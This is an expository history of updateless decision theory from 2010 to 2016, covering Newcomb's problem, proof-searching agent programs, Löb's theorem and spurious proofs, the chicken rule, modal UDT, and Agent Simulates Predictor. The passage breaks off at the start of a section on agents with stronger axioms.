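# Agent Simulates Predictor and other problem cases for updateless decision theory, 2010 to 2016

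## How updateless decision theory became a search for proofs

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under most theories of choice, an agent observes the world, revises its beliefs, and then takes whichever action now looks best. A UDT agent instead picks the policy (a plan with a response to every observation it might make) that looks best by its initial beliefs, and then follows it without revising those beliefs. The theory is meant for agents whose choices others can predict. The clearest example is a computer program, since anyone with a copy of the code can run it in advance.

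Between 2010 and 2016, a small group tried to define UDT exactly enough to write it as a program. Their program chooses by proving theorems about its own actions. It handles the best-known puzzle about predictable agents correctly, but it does worse than a much cruder program on some other puzzles.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known puzzle comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

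The argument for two-boxing is that the contents no longer change, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, or $1,000 instead of nothing). Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, accepts this argument. But agents who accept it nearly always find the opaque box empty. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version with two transparent boxes. He holds that two-boxing is the rational choice there, while granting that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million dollars.

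The dispute looks different if the agent is a program and the predictor works by running its code. The prediction and the action are then results of the same computation, so a program that gets the same input both times cannot return "one box" to the predictor and "two boxes" at the table. A programmer can write a program that collects $1,000,000 or one that collects $1,000, but not one that collects $1,001,000 or $0. The people who built UDT took the programmer's point of view, as Eliezer Yudkowsky had already done in timeless decision theory. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) states the core of that theory as advice to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, wherever it runs.

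### Choosing without updating

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. Its programmer supplies a list of "world programs" and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. For each candidate Y, S works out how the world programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. The choice of Y determines the result wherever a world program calls S, and also the output of any other subroutine in a world program that always gives the same output as S.

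No real agent can trace all the logical consequences of its output. Dai therefore assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that assigns probabilities to them, and listed how to build it as an open problem.

S never discards the world programs that conflict with what it has observed. Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, shows the effect. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai's agent starts with $100. If the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that updates on seeing heads considers only the $100 loss and refuses, while UDT pays because it still counts the tails outcome.

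Early in 2010 Dai found a flaw in this first version, now called UDT1. In the problem that shows the flaw, someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and must choose left or right without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

UDT1 looks for the best output for the input it receives, so copy 1 has to work out what its choosing left would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also goes left, then by symmetry choosing right implies that copy 2 goes right, and both options appear to be worth $0, which is plainly wrong. If choosing left instead implies that copy 2 goes right, then by symmetry choosing right implies that copy 2 goes left. Both options then appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 might as well go left. Copy 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also goes left and they get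 nothing.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has each copy set its label aside and compare whole mappings from labels to choices. There are four. The two that send both labels the same way pay nothing, and the two that separate them pay $10 to each copy. The code breaks the tie by some fixed rule, and since both copies do the identical calculation before they consult their labels, both settle on the same mapping, say "1 goes left, 2 goes right". Each then reads off its own part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule compactly. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

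EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · V(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world programs, M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f, and V(E) is the utility of E. Let f* be the mapping with the highest total. On input X, return f*(X).

UDT1 can also coordinate perfectly if its mathematical intuition subroutine has the right beliefs built in, such as that "left" from copy 1 leads to the good outcome and "left" from copy 2 to the bad one. But then whoever wrote the subroutine has already decided which copy does what. UDT1.1 doesn't need this help when the agents share their code and preferences. Dai did not claim a solution for agents with different code or preferences.

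### Slepnev's program

UDT1.1 still depended on a subroutine that nobody knew how to write. Researchers tried to replace it with something definite, working partly on LessWrong, the discussion site where Dai posted, and partly on a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. Besides Dai, the main contributors were Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong), Vladimir Nesov and Gary Drescher. Slepnev (2011), in *Example decision theory problem*, called the group a "small clique" and asked whether LessWrong's readers could do better; one of them replied that the clique could go a month between emails. The same post made public a puzzle that Drescher had proposed in April 2010, Agent Simulates Predictor, in which extra computing power costs the agent money. Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire joined later, when much of the work had moved to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute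 (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and to the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

Slepnev's proposal began as an email to the list. As Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, sets it up, the world is a program U that takes no input and returns a utility. U calls the agent, a program A that also takes no input and returns a number standing for an action. (With no input there is only one thing to decide, so a policy is just an action and the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 disappears.) Both programs are deterministic, and A has the source code of both. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem comes to this:

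```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    extra  = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first call to A is the prediction and the second is the act. A now goes through all formal proofs up to some maximum length and records every theorem of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". It then finds the theorem with the largest u and returns the corresponding a.

In Newcomb's problem the two theorems one would hope for have very short proofs. Assume A()=1. Then `opaque` is 1,000,000, `extra` is 0, and U returns 1,000,000. Assume A()=2. Then `opaque` is 0, `extra` is 1,000, and U returns 1,000. So the search finds

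- A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000
- A()=2 implies U()=1,000

without any look at A's own code. A returns 1 and gets the million.

"Implies" here is the conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Since A in fact returns 1, "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" is true, but so is "A()=2 implies U()=10,000,000". If A had found a proof of the second statement, it would have taken both boxes to get ten million dollars. But A cannot find such a proof as long as the proof system is consistent. If A returned 2 because of that proof, U() would be 1,000, and the system could prove this by carrying out the short calculation. It would then have proved that U() is both 10,000,000 and 1,000, which is a contradiction.

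The same reasoning rules out most stray theorems about two-boxing. Suppose the search found "A()=2 implies U()=5" as well as the intended theorem, "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Together they prove "A() is not 2", and one or two more lines prove "A()=2 implies U()=10,000,000", which A's search cannot have found. So a stray theorem can appear only if its proof is so long that the extra lines would exceed the limit. A proof that A returns 1 does exist, since one can trace the program's entire run step by step, but it is longer than the search it traces.

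For the program above, A could manage without proofs by putting 1 and then 2 in place of each call to A, running U both times, and comparing the results, as Slepnev conceded in the discussion under the post. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gave a case where this method fails. The predictor is a separate program B, written quite differently from A, that provably returns the same answer, and the first line of U now calls B. Substituting values for A doesn't change B's answer, so two-boxing appears to add $1,000 in any case, and the substituting agent two-boxes. The proof-searching agent can use the theorem that B()=A(). Assuming A()=1 then yields B()=1 and a full box, while assuming A()=2 yields an empty one, so the agent one-boxes as before. It works out for itself where in the world its decision makes a difference, which is the job Dai had assigned to mathematical intuition.

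Requiring an agent's probabilities to be accurate is not enough, as a comment under Slepnev's post shows. In its example, a world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent is nearly certain that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 995 less than it could have. Yet both conditionals are true, the first because its premise is false. Provability is a stricter requirement than truth, and how much stricter depends on what the proof system can prove about the agent itself.

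### The logic behind the search

The usual choice of proof system is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be encoded as numbers, and PA is strong enough to prove theorems about what a program returns and about what PA itself can prove. A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

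Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what PA can prove about its own reliability. If PA proves "if X is provable in PA, then X", then PA proves X. PA can therefore prove that conditional, which expresses trust in its own proofs, only for statements it proves anyway.

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) gives a small example. Let X be "2+2=5". PA refutes X, so within PA the claim "X is not provable" is equivalent to "if X is provable, then X". If PA proved that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=5. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove that 2+2=5 is unprovable. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, it follows that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. The example also shows that a system can be consistent without being sound. Adding the axiom "PA proves 2+2=5" to PA creates no contradiction,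 because PA cannot refute it, but the enlarged system is unsound because the axiom is false.

This limit protects Slepnev's agent. The argument that A one-boxes takes only a few lines, but it assumes that PA is consistent, which a person can grant but PA cannot prove. If PA could prove it, the search would soon find proofs that "A()=1", then that "A() is not 2", and then that two-boxing yields ten million dollars, and the agent would make the wrong choice.

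The limit on proof length complicates such arguments, because one has to check whether a given proof fits under it. In 2011 Slepnev published a version of the agent that has no limit and instead uses a provability oracle, an imaginary component that takes any statement in the language of PA and immediately answers whether PA proves it. No computer could do this for every statement, but the oracle makes the mathematics much simpler, because the agent finds out that a proof exists exactly when one does. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) also uses one.

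Löb's theorem can also determine an agent's decision directly. Suppose a program A asks the oracle whether PA proves "A()=1", then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 2 otherwise. PA can prove from the code that if "A()=1" is provable, then A()=1, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A()=1". The oracle answers yes and the program returns 1, regardless of the payoffs. If the two numbers in the code are swapped, the same argument shows that the program returns 2. A proof about what an agent will do can thus be the reason the agent does it, which is how spurious proofs, though valid, lead a utility-seeking agent to the worse action.

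## Valid proofs that lead the agent to the worse action

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take action 5, which yields 5, or action 10, which yields 10. The agent has its own source code and the world's, and nobody predicts or copies it. Any sensible decision procedure should take 10. A program that chooses by searching for proofs may still take 5, even if every theorem it relies on is true.

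The agent should compare "A()=5 implies U()=5" with "A()=10 implies U()=10", and PA proves both easily. But suppose it finds a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" first and stops looking. It then compares 5 with 0 and takes 5. The agent does not take 10 because it found this proof, and the conditional is true only because the agent does not take 10, which makes its premise false. The conditional is a spurious counterfactual, and its proof is a spurious proof.

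Slepnev's 2010 program mostly avoided this because it kept collecting theorems up to its length limit instead of stopping at the first. But the limit is an arbitrary constant that nobody can derive from the world program, as Slepnev complained in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Without a limit, the search needs another stopping rule, and if it stops at the first utility it proves for each action, that utility may be spurious.

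### How Löb's theorem produces the bad choice

This shows only that taking 5 would be self-consistent. Benson-Tilsen gave an argument in PA that the agent does take 5, with an asterisk on each of the two steps that need extra information about the agent.

1. PA proves "A()=5 implies U()=5" from the code of U.
2. PA proves that a proof of this theorem exists.
3. (*) PA proves that A finds this theorem in its search.
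4. Suppose "A()=5" is provable. Then "A() is not 10" is provable too.
5. So "A()=10 implies U()=0" is provable, because its premise is refutable.
6. (*) So A finds "A()=10 implies U()=0" in its search.
7. So A compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.

PA has now proved that if "A()=5" is provable, then A()=5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "A()=5". If PA is sound, the agent takes 5.

The asterisks mark where the argument moves from "a proof exists" to "A finds it". This step, which leads the agent to the worse action, requires PA to prove a good deal about the order in which A searches. In particular, PA must prove that any proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" comes before any proof that assigns action 10 a different utility. PA can't always prove this, because the same argument with the actions exchanged would then prove "A()=10", and PA would be inconsistent.

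*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013) considers an agent that accepts any action with a provable utility of at least 7. This agent avoids the problem because it acts on a single conditional, about the action it then takes, so the premise is true and the agent gets the utility it proved. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available, so perhaps they too could settle for a good enough action and never need the comparison between actions that causes the problem.

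Fallenstein's note also explains why that hope fails. Consider a realistic-looking agent that abandons its fallback action only if it can prove that some alternative yields more utility. The agent has to use a conditional to assign a utility to the fallback, and if it abandons the fallback, that conditional has a false premise. Suppose the fallback is to take 10 and the alternative is to take 5. A proof of "A()=10 implies U()=1" would lead the agent to take 5, which would make the premise false and the conditional therefore true.

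### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Nesov and another participant asked for a formal example, and on March 25, 2012 Slepnev, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, supplied one. It separates the agent from the part that looks for proofs. A program Q produces a proof, and the agent A checks it:

```
def U():
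    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    if P validly proves that some action a is best:
        return a
    decide by other means
```

A proof that a is best must establish, for some number u, that taking a yields exactly u and that not taking a yields at most u. Q is a separate program because a proof cannot be long enough to contain a statement about what A does when given that very proof, but it can contain the short expression A(Q()).

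Action 1 gives a utility of 5 and any other action gives 10, so action 1 is the worse choice. Let X be the statement "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and if A(Q()) is not 1, then U() is at most 5". Q searches through all proofs, looking only for a proof of X, and returns it when it finds one.

If X is provable, Q finds the proof. A checks it, finds no error and returns 1. U then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this argument from the source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. Q therefore finds the proof, and A takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have gotten 10.

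A checks that the proof is valid, but that does not protect it here. In the comments, Nesov attributed the danger to Q's selectiveness. An ordinary proof search accepts any proof that settles the question, including the natural proof that action 1 is worse, whereas Q skips natural proofs and keeps searching for one that favors action 1. Because the agent acts on whatever Q returns, this bias is enough to make the desired proof exist. The same construction could lead the agent to take any action.

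Slepnev described how a designer might build something like Q by accident. Suppose that U performs a long computation before returning 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best must then include the steps of that computation, which makes it long. The spurious proof in favor of action 1 doesn't need those steps, so it stays about as short as before. If the proof searcher saves time by starting with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. And if the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the agent could take the right action because of a spurious proof, so good test results would be weak evidence that the searcher avoids spurious proofs.

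A reader asked whether U could lead an agent to the worse action if the agent simply lists all proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader posted several attempts to construct such a case. Slepnev found gaps in the early attempts and questioned a step in a later one. The example proves that a valid proof can lead an agent to the worse action, but it doesn't show how often this would happen to an agent that simply searches proofs by length.

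### The chicken rule

Nesov had already devised a remedy. In April 2011 he formulated a rule for the mailing list: if an action implies an absurdity, perform it immediately. That December, after Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result in that setting. Slepnev published it on December 18, 2011, under the name "playing chicken with the universe". The agent has a provability oracle for a formal system S, such as PA, and follows three steps:

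1. If S proves "A() is not a" for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found.

If the agent finds a proof in S that it will not take some action, it takes that action. If S is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false.

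In Newcomb's problem this is enough to guarantee one-boxing. S proves the two intended theorems from the code of U alone, as in the 2010 version. Suppose S also proved some other utility for one-boxing, say "A()=1 implies U()=42". The two conditionals about one-boxing would imply "A() is not 1", and the rule would then make A return an action that S had proved it would not take. (If S had also ruled out two-boxing, A might return 2 instead of 1, but S would still have proved a falsehood.) A sound S proves no falsehoods, so it proves no second utility for one-boxing, and by the same argument none for two-boxing. The agent therefore finds exactly the two intended theorems and takes one box.

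Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent if the rule fired, and a reader corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound". Slepnev and a commenter then worked out how far the soundness assumption could be weakened. For the action that the agent checks first, consistency is enough. If S proves "A() is not a", it can also prove that this proof exists. It can then prove from the agent's code that A returns a, so S is inconsistent. For the second of two actions, it is enough that S remains consistent with the added axiom "S is consistent".

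As with the 2010 program, S itself cannot prove that the agent one-boxes, because if it could, the agent would take both boxes. S can still prove conditionals such as "A()=2 implies U()=1,000", which are all the agent needs. The rule prevents the agent from knowing its decision but still lets it know what depends on that decision.

The same mechanism breaks the derivation in the 5-and-10 problem. A proof of "A()=5" still yields a proof of "A() is not 10", but the agent now responds to that second proof by taking 10. PA can therefore no longer prove that if "A()=5" is provable, then A()=5, which is the premise Löb's theorem requires.

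### A version without an oracle

In March 2012 Nesov described a finite form of the rule, for an agent that searches proofs in order of length. Suppose the designer knows that the intended conditionals have proofs of length at most L. A spurious conditional can mislead the agent only if it also has a proof of length at most L. Combining the proofs of a spurious and an intended conditional about the same action gives a proof that the agent does not take that action, and this proof is only a few steps longer than 2L.

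Let M be enough steps for the search to cover all proofs of length L or less. Using only ordinary computation, the agent first runs its proof system for M steps, and if it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action. A sound system never produces such a proof. Therefore no spurious conditional has a proof of length L or less, and the agent finds the intended conditionals first.

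The drawback is that somebody has to know L in advance, which the oracle version doesn't require. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, where the two proofs just follow the code of U. But if a world program's dependence on the agent is hidden, there may be no indication of how long the useful proofs are.

### Whether the agent could do without the rule

The rule seems ad hoc, and Benson-Tilsen asked whether a better search order could replace it. In his model, the agent has finitely many actions and an oracle. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether PA proves that the action leads to each one, and records the first for which it does. The world is transparent, meaning that the true conditional for each action is always provable.

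In this model, the agent records either the true utility of an action or the first utility on that action's list. If PA proves a false utility for an action, it has proved two incompatible utilities, so it proves that the agent will not take the action. Every conditional about the action is then provable, so the oracle answers yes to the first utility on the list.

Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem the list for action 5 begins with 5 and the list for action 10 begins with 0. PA can prove from the code that if "A() is not 10" is provable, the agent records 0 for action 10, compares it with 5 and does not take 10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A() is not 10", and the agent takes 5. This argument does not depend on the true payoff of action 10, which could be ten million.

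Starting every list with the highest possible utility, or with an extra symbol that ranks above all utilities, avoids this problem. PA can prove that an action leads to this fictitious payoff only by proving that the agent won't take the action. The agent would then choose an action with the fictitious payoff, and PA would have proved something false. This is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other way of starting the lists guarantees the best action for every assignment of payoffs. If the lowest starting value is less than some possible utility, there are payoffs for which the agent never takes the action whose list starts with that value, however much the action pays.

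A different order may still succeed on a particular problem, and the theorem covers only agents whose search order is simple and known to them. But in November 2014 Benson-Tilsen gave an argument that does not depend on the order. Suppose PA can prove from an agent's code that whenever "A() is not a" is provable, A does not take a. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that A does not take a, even in a world where a brings a large reward. To keep an action available, an agent must be ready to take it even if it finds a proof that it won't.

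Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that this conclusion is uncomfortable, since the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is unclear whether the agent would keep the chicken rule or delete it if it could edit its own source code. The rule also doesn't carry over cleanly to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. Such an agent evaluates a policy by conditioning on the statement that it follows that policy, which is undefined if the agent assigns that statement probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. But in the framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

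### Modal UDT

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, November 2014) presents a version in which the chicken rule no longer appears as a separate step. It replaces programs with formulas of provability logic, which is used to study what theories of arithmetic can express about their own proofs. Provability logic adds a box symbol to ordinary propositional logic, and "□X" means "PA proves X". A formula for the agent's action can refer to proofs about that action, and the logic provides the self-reference that a program would get from containing its own source code.

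The resulting agent is called modal UDT. In the form Fallenstein used, it starts with the best outcome and checks each action in turn to see whether PA proves that the action implies that outcome. It takes the first action that passes. If none does, it moves to the next best outcome, and so on down to the worst. If no action provably implies any outcome, it takes a default action.

The search order now serves the same purpose as the rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that the action implies the best outcome, and the search would stop at the top of the list. Fallenstein pointed out that some spurious conditionals are still provable. Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem checks action 10 before action 5. PA can prove that the agent takes 10, and hence that action 5 implies a payoff of 10. This does no harm, because the agent has already found its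 proof about action 10. The agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

Because provability logic is decidable, an ordinary program can also compute what modal UDT does on any problem stated in that logic. Fallenstein wrote such a program in Haskell.

Modal UDT still assumes a lot about the world. Slepnev called a problem "fair" if every action logically implies an outcome and the agent can prove it. Fallenstein used a related condition, that the outcome provably depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides. For any such problem, modal UDT obtains the best outcome if it searches for proofs in PA plus suitable true axioms. The simplest suitable axioms list what each action leads to. The result would be nearly trivial if these were required, but for each problem it is enough to add some finite number of consistency axioms: that PA is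 consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on. In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory expressible in the same logic, provided modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets.

No fixed number is enough for all problems. For any agent, one can build a problem that rewards every action except the one that agent takes. The problem satisfies Fallenstein's condition, since it gives the same reward to everyone who takes the same action, but the agent it was built around always loses.

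If the outcome depends on proofs about the agent as well as on its action, modal UDT can fail even when every relevant conditional is provable. Fallenstein gave an example with a safe and a risky action. If we assign utilities to the outcomes, the safe action yields 5, and the risky one yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. Modal UDT takes the safe action and gets 5, although a program that always takes the risky one gets 10.

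The reason is again Löb's theorem. "The safe action implies 5" is provable, so the search ends no later than that proof, and the agent takes the risky action only if it has proved that this action implies 10 or 5. Now suppose PA also proves that the risky action implies 0. If the agent takes the risky action, PA has proved two different payoffs for it, and so proves that the agent won't take it, which makes the payoff 0. Thus if "the risky action implies 0" is provable, it is true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the risky action implies 0. The agent avoids the risky action because of what would happen if PA had proved something false.

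Slepnev later called modal UDT a local peak among such ideas. He doubted that it could lead much further, because the real world looks less like a modal formula than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple local rules. He also thought that two such agents facing each other would be unable to predict one another, and that neither would prove enough about the consequences of its actions to choose.

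## Why more computing power can hurt: Agent Simulates Predictor and Wei Dai's problems

Dai was worrying about agents that predict each other before Slepnev wrote a proof-searching program. The early examples mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 5, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so a causal decision theorist always defects. Two copies of a program that runs timeless decision theory (TDT) cooperate, because each chooses as though it controlled the output of both.

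### A defector among cooperators

In August 2009 Dai described a game for three programs. Two of them run TDT, have unrelated goals (paperclips and staples) and cannot modify themselves. A contestant writes the third program, and the TDT programs read its source code. Two of the three, picked at random, then play a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing which program they face.

Suppose the contestant submits a program that follows causal decision theory. Each of the two TDT programs is equally likely to face the other or the contestant's. If a TDT program cooperates, the other TDT program does too, so its expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and the contestant's program defects against it and gets 6. If the contestant had submitted a TDT program, all three would have cooperated and it would have got only 5. So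 even a contestant who believes in TDT should submit the causal program. The puzzle became known as 2TDT-1CDT.

Yudkowsky replied that TDT was never meant for such cases, because the TDT programs here respond to how the contestant's program decides as well as to what it does. The TDT programs might also adopt a policy of defecting whenever the third program is causal, which would give the contestant a reason to submit TDT. Another commenter objected that this policy would deter only a designer that responds to incentives, which evolution doesn't.

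In 2023 Dai restated the puzzle with a random mutation in place of the contestant. The mutation turns one member of a population of TDT or UDT agents into a causal decision theorist, and everyone knows that this has happened but not to whom. With the payoffs above, the others keep cooperating as long as the chance of meeting another cooperator is more than one in five, and the mutant gets 6 from each of them.

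One reader thought the mutant profits from being different from the rest of the population, not from using causal decision theory. That seems right, since a program that always defects would do just as well. But the mutant still has good reason not to become a UDT agent, and a major argument for UDT had been that other agents would want to become more like UDT agents.

### Moving second

In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested that agents who predict each other have a logical order of moves, which may differ from their order in time. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B logically moves first. B can treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given.

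Moving second helps in rock-paper-scissors but hurts in chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The driver who moves first can throw the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the other to swerve or crash. Yudkowsky held that extra computing power should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always use less of it. Dai doubted that a TDT agent could do this. Its opponents might reason the same way and also use less, or they might distrust it because they could not simulate it.

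Dai then gave an example in which UDT itself fails. Two similar but not identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second player sees the first player's move. An agent that updated on this observation would no longer regard the two choices as correlated, and would defect. UDT doesn't update on it, so it still regards them as correlated. But suppose the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first. Once it has calculated the first player's move, it is no longer uncertain about that move, so it stops regarding the choices as correlated and defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 5 they would get by cooperating.

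The first player can foresee this without simulating the second, as long as it knows that the second player can simulate it and will defect afterward. In Dai's formulation, the second player can't decline to run the simulation, because the "mathematical intuition" subroutine determines how to calculate consequences, and UDT does not optimize that subroutine.

### The $10 demand game

Extra predictive power is also a handicap in a bargaining game that Slepnev listed as the "stupid winner paradox". Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each. But a human who faces a superintelligence can demand $9. The superintelligence predicts this, and its best response is to ask for $1.

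*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the LessWrong user Gram_Stone, quotes a 2015 description of the game by Nate Soares and Fallenstein. Their human player needs only a vague idea of how UDT works and to have heard that it predicts very well. Soares and Fallenstein credited the game to Slepnev's 2011 post on Agent Simulates Predictor. Dai could not find it there and claimed to be the first to propose it, "as far as I know".

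Gram_Stone's own version limits the total to $3, so the interesting choices are $1 and $2. It also shows that the predictor need not be perfect. If the predictor is right with probability p, a human who writes $2 gets 2p dollars on average, while one who writes $1 always gets $1. Writing $2 is therefore better whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

Several commenters attributed this result entirely to the familiar power of commitment. A player who shows a written "9" and leaves the room gets the same result, and a rock resting on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver at chicken. The human in the demand game doesn't show a number or make a binding promise, but the opponent's ability to predict has the same effect as a commitment. One commenter asked whether the UDT agent could rewrite itself to demand $9 every time. That would help only if the human found out before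 choosing. Otherwise both would demand $9 and get nothing.

### Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem

Drescher turned the difficulty into a problem with one agent and one predictor, Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), and proposed it on the decision-theory mailing list in April 2010. Drescher credited Dai and others with discussing prisoner's dilemma cases of the same kind earlier. That November, Slepnev summarized ASP in a comment under a LessWrong post about UDT, as one of five open problems, along with 2TDT-1CDT and the demand game. Slepnev posted it in full on May 19, 2011, with Drescher's permission. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists that post and a related one by Nesov.

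Agent Simulates Predictor uses the boxes and payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of simulating the agent in detail. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

The agent can therefore calculate what the predictor will do. It assigns probability 1 to one of the two predictions, whichever action it considers. Because it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, it calculates that two-boxing yields $1,000 more. The predictor can follow this reasoning without knowing how the simulation will turn out, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It would have done better with a decision theory that one-boxes here, provided the predictor could work out that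 the agent would one-box.

The agent loses $999,000 because the predictor correctly foresees how the agent will use its computing power. Some readers mistakenly thought this was contradictory, as if the predictor had to be both right and wrong.

### Slepnev's formal model

Slepnev's model uses the agent from *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which searches all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proved utility. The predictor searches only proofs up to a much smaller length N. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. It also has what Slepnev called an "epistemic advantage", an axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

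Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor does not yet know X, but it can reason as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to trace the predictor's entire run, so it will prove that the opaque box holds X.
2. It will therefore prove "A()=1 implies U()=X" and "A()=2 implies U()=X+1,000".
3. Suppose that the agent nevertheless one-boxes. Since it takes the action with the highest proved utility, it must also have proved "A()=1 implies U()=Y", for some Y of at least X+1,000.
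4. X and Y are different, so the two theorems about one-boxing together prove "A() is not 1".
5. But the agent did return 1, and its proof system can prove this by tracing the agent's run. The system is therefore inconsistent.
6. By the predictor's extra axiom, this is impossible. So the agent two-boxes.

The argument is short enough to fit under the limit N and works for any X. The predictor finds it and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then proves that one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000. A one-line program that always returns 1 would have received the million, because the predictor could have proved almost at once that it would one-box.

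The model doesn't specify what the predictor does when it finds no proof. A suggestion in the discussion was that it should leave the opaque box empty. One reader proposed a predictor that looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and fills the opaque box only if it finds one. The agent would still two-box for the same reason as before.

In 2010, a reader suggested that an updateless agent might one-box even after seeing that the box is empty, just as it pays in counterfactual mugging after seeing that it lost the coin toss. Slepnev answered that the agent would need a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to predict one-boxing. Existing versions of the program couldn't find one, because the agent doesn't know in advance that it will use only a small part of its computing resources. Although UDT doesn't update on observations, these programs had no way to set aside something they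 had proved.

The agent also could not decide not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev said that the existing formalizations had no concept of "stop thinking". Another reader suggested that the agent might prove that using any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. Even if it did, the program has no rule for acting on this result, so it would still find the long proofs and use them.

The predictor's extra axiom also drew the objection that the agent has no matching axiom about the predictor. The agent can't be given one, because if two systems each assume the other's consistency, each can prove its own consistency, and both are therefore inconsistent. Without its extra axiom, the predictor could not prove what the agent will do. But if it leaves the box empty whenever it finds no proof, the agent still gets $1,000.

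### When the agent has the stronger axioms

In 2015 LaVictoire examined what happens when the agent has the stronger axioms instead. The agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic (PA). ZFC can prove that PA is sound.

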